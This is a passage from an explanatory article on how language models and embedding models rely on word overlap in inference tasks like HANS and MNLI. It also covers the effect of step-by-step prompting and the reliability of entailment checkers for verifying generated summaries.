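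A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better inference. The same study added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, and GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The graphs seem to exaggerate small differences between the texts, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often. On HANS this corrected more errors than it caused.

Small models can still do very badly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for Gemma 3 1B, where guessing gives 50%. Strengthening some of its attention heads by half raised accuracy to 54.9%. These heads help process sentences such as "What did the lawyer see?", where "what" is far from its verb, "see". The gain is tiny and the paper gives only overall accuracy, so it could come from a change in how often the model answers "entailment".

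A low score may also mean that the model hasn't understood the task. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been pretrained. On HANS and three other inference datasets, these models did poorly without worked examples and much better with one, and the gains levelled off at around ten. An 8-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained themselves stayed at chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI through 2 trillion tokens of text, while a 70-billion-parameter model soon pulled ahead on most of the tests. They found almost no HANS sentences in the training data of these two models, so memorisation is unlikely to inflate HANS scores, at least for models trained on similar text.

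Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the mistakes that the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters) made on MNLI. All 40 involved some ambiguity, and in one case 31 of 100 human annotators had given the model's answer. These mistakes don't look like overlap errors. But few pairs in MNLI's development set break the overlap rule, so a sample of 40 mistakes could include none of them even if the model got them all wrong.

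No one seems to have published HANS results for the strongest models of late 2026. These models may well get nearly every example right, given how much GPT-4o had already improved on BERT. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether they make the reverse error of rejecting a true entailment because the sentences share few words, since HANS contains no pairs with low overlap.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

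The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps is mixed. In the Edinburgh study of bias, step-by-step prompts reduced the influence of believed hypotheses in all four models, by about 10 points in the three smaller ones and 3 in the largest. But the same prompts lowered every model's score on pairs with new names, so they did not make the models better at inference by this measure.

The measure may explain part of this result. The area under the curve depends on how well a model's confidence ranks the pairs, and a model that has written out an argument may assign almost the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. Measuring accuracy instead would show whether the reasoning itself made the answers worse.

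*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found much larger benefits on invalid arguments. One such argument concludes "A" from "if A then B" and "B". Every word of the conclusion occurs in the premises, so the overlap rule would accept it, much as BERT accepted clauses taken from "if" sentences in HANS. The table gives the percentage of invalid "if" arguments about knowledge and belief that each model rejected.

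| Model | Direct answer | With worked examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.7 | 88.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 1.7 | 30.0 |

Reasoning helped all three models, but worked examples helped the two GPT models more. The GPT models could evidently recognise the fallacy but needed a hint about what the task required. People commit this fallacy too, so the models' direct answers do not necessarily come from word overlap. Each figure appears to be based on about 60 problems, and the paper's results for two fallacies are identical in every row, which may be a copying error.

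None of these experiments used a model that reasons at length by default, as many current models do. The closest evidence comes from Grok 4.7, the exception in the noun-removal tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, but those tests didn't vary word overlap.

### Word overlap in the models' internal representations

A model can answer an inference question correctly and still represent sentences with similar words as if they had similar meanings. This matters because many systems turn each text into a vector, called an embedding, and treat texts with nearby vectors as similar in meaning, without asking the model a question.

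Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested such vectors with sets of three sentences.

- The anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- The paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- The distractor is "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

Seven of the distractor's eight words occur in the anchor, but only three of the paraphrase's six do. A vector that captures meaning should nevertheless place the anchor nearer to the paraphrase. Let a, p and x be the vectors for the anchor, paraphrase and distractor, each scaled to length 1. The success rate over N triplets is

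success rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[dist(a, p) < min(dist(a, x), dist(p, x))]

The term in square brackets counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The distance depends only on the angle between two vectors:

dist(u, v)² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Suppose the cosine is 0.80 for anchor and paraphrase, 0.95 for anchor and distractor, and 0.78 for paraphrase and distractor. The distances are then 0.63, 0.32 and 0.66, so the triplet fails. If the three distances were ordered at random, one triplet in three would succeed on average.

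Rizwan and colleagues measured this at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction training, and at every layer of two embedding models. In the ordinary language models, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Instruction training helped mainly in the second half of the network. Errors caused by shared words never disappeared completely.

The two embedding models, based on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, did almost perfectly on the CounterFact dataset, where distractors change the name, as in "Justin Fleming was originally from" and "Andrew Durante is originally from". On the other dataset, SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as whether pizza boxes are open or closed, or only a relation, such as inside or outside.

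These models distinguish sentences well when the nouns differ but poorly when the nouns stay the same. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training rewards whichever difference is easiest to detect, often a name or other prominent noun. Decomposable Attention made similar errors on SNLI, where it missed differences elsewhere in the sentence when the nouns matched.

But failing a triplet doesn't mean a model would get the inference wrong. An embedding represents everything about a sentence, including its wording, in one vector, so a distractor may be nearby only because wording takes up much of that vector. A language model given the premise and hypothesis together can compare them word by word, so it may have the information needed to tell "inside" from "outside" even when the distance between the vectors is small.

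### Checking generated text against its sources

Developers can use an entailment model to check a language model's summary or answer. The source is the premise, and each generated sentence is a hypothesis. The entailment model flags any sentence that the source doesn't entail.

Both overlap errors would matter here. Suppose the source reads "the court fined Acme after Borealis complained", and the summary reads "the court fined Borealis after Acme complained". Every word matches, so a checker that relied on the overlap rule would miss the serious mistake of naming the wrong company as the one fined. It would also flag accurate sentences that use new words, which would push developers towards summaries that copy the source.

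The closest recent evidence comes from two automatic measures of summary quality. BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in two texts, and BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write decoys for articles in a standard summarisation dataset. Each decoy reuses the article's wording but doesn't summarise it. The decoy scored at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases with BERTScore and 20% with BARTScore.

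The 64% shows that a measure designed to capture meaning can score shared words higher than a good summary. It is not an error rate for fact-checking, because neither measure is an entailment model. An entailment checker might rightly accept some of the decoys, since a bad summary can still be faithful to its source.

The bias towards believed statements poses a different risk, which is that a model used to check answers may approve unsupported ones. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions from a company's staff rulebook. The language model might give an answer that comes from its pretraining data and isn't in the rulebook. A checker with the same bias could then approve the answer because its own pretraining data also presented it as true. In the Edinburgh tests, even the least biased model accepted unsupported statements 19 percentage points more often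 when it believed them.

Developers can test for this problem by swapping the names in both the source and the generated text for others of the same type, then rerunning the checker. If the result changes, the checker was relying on something about the names.
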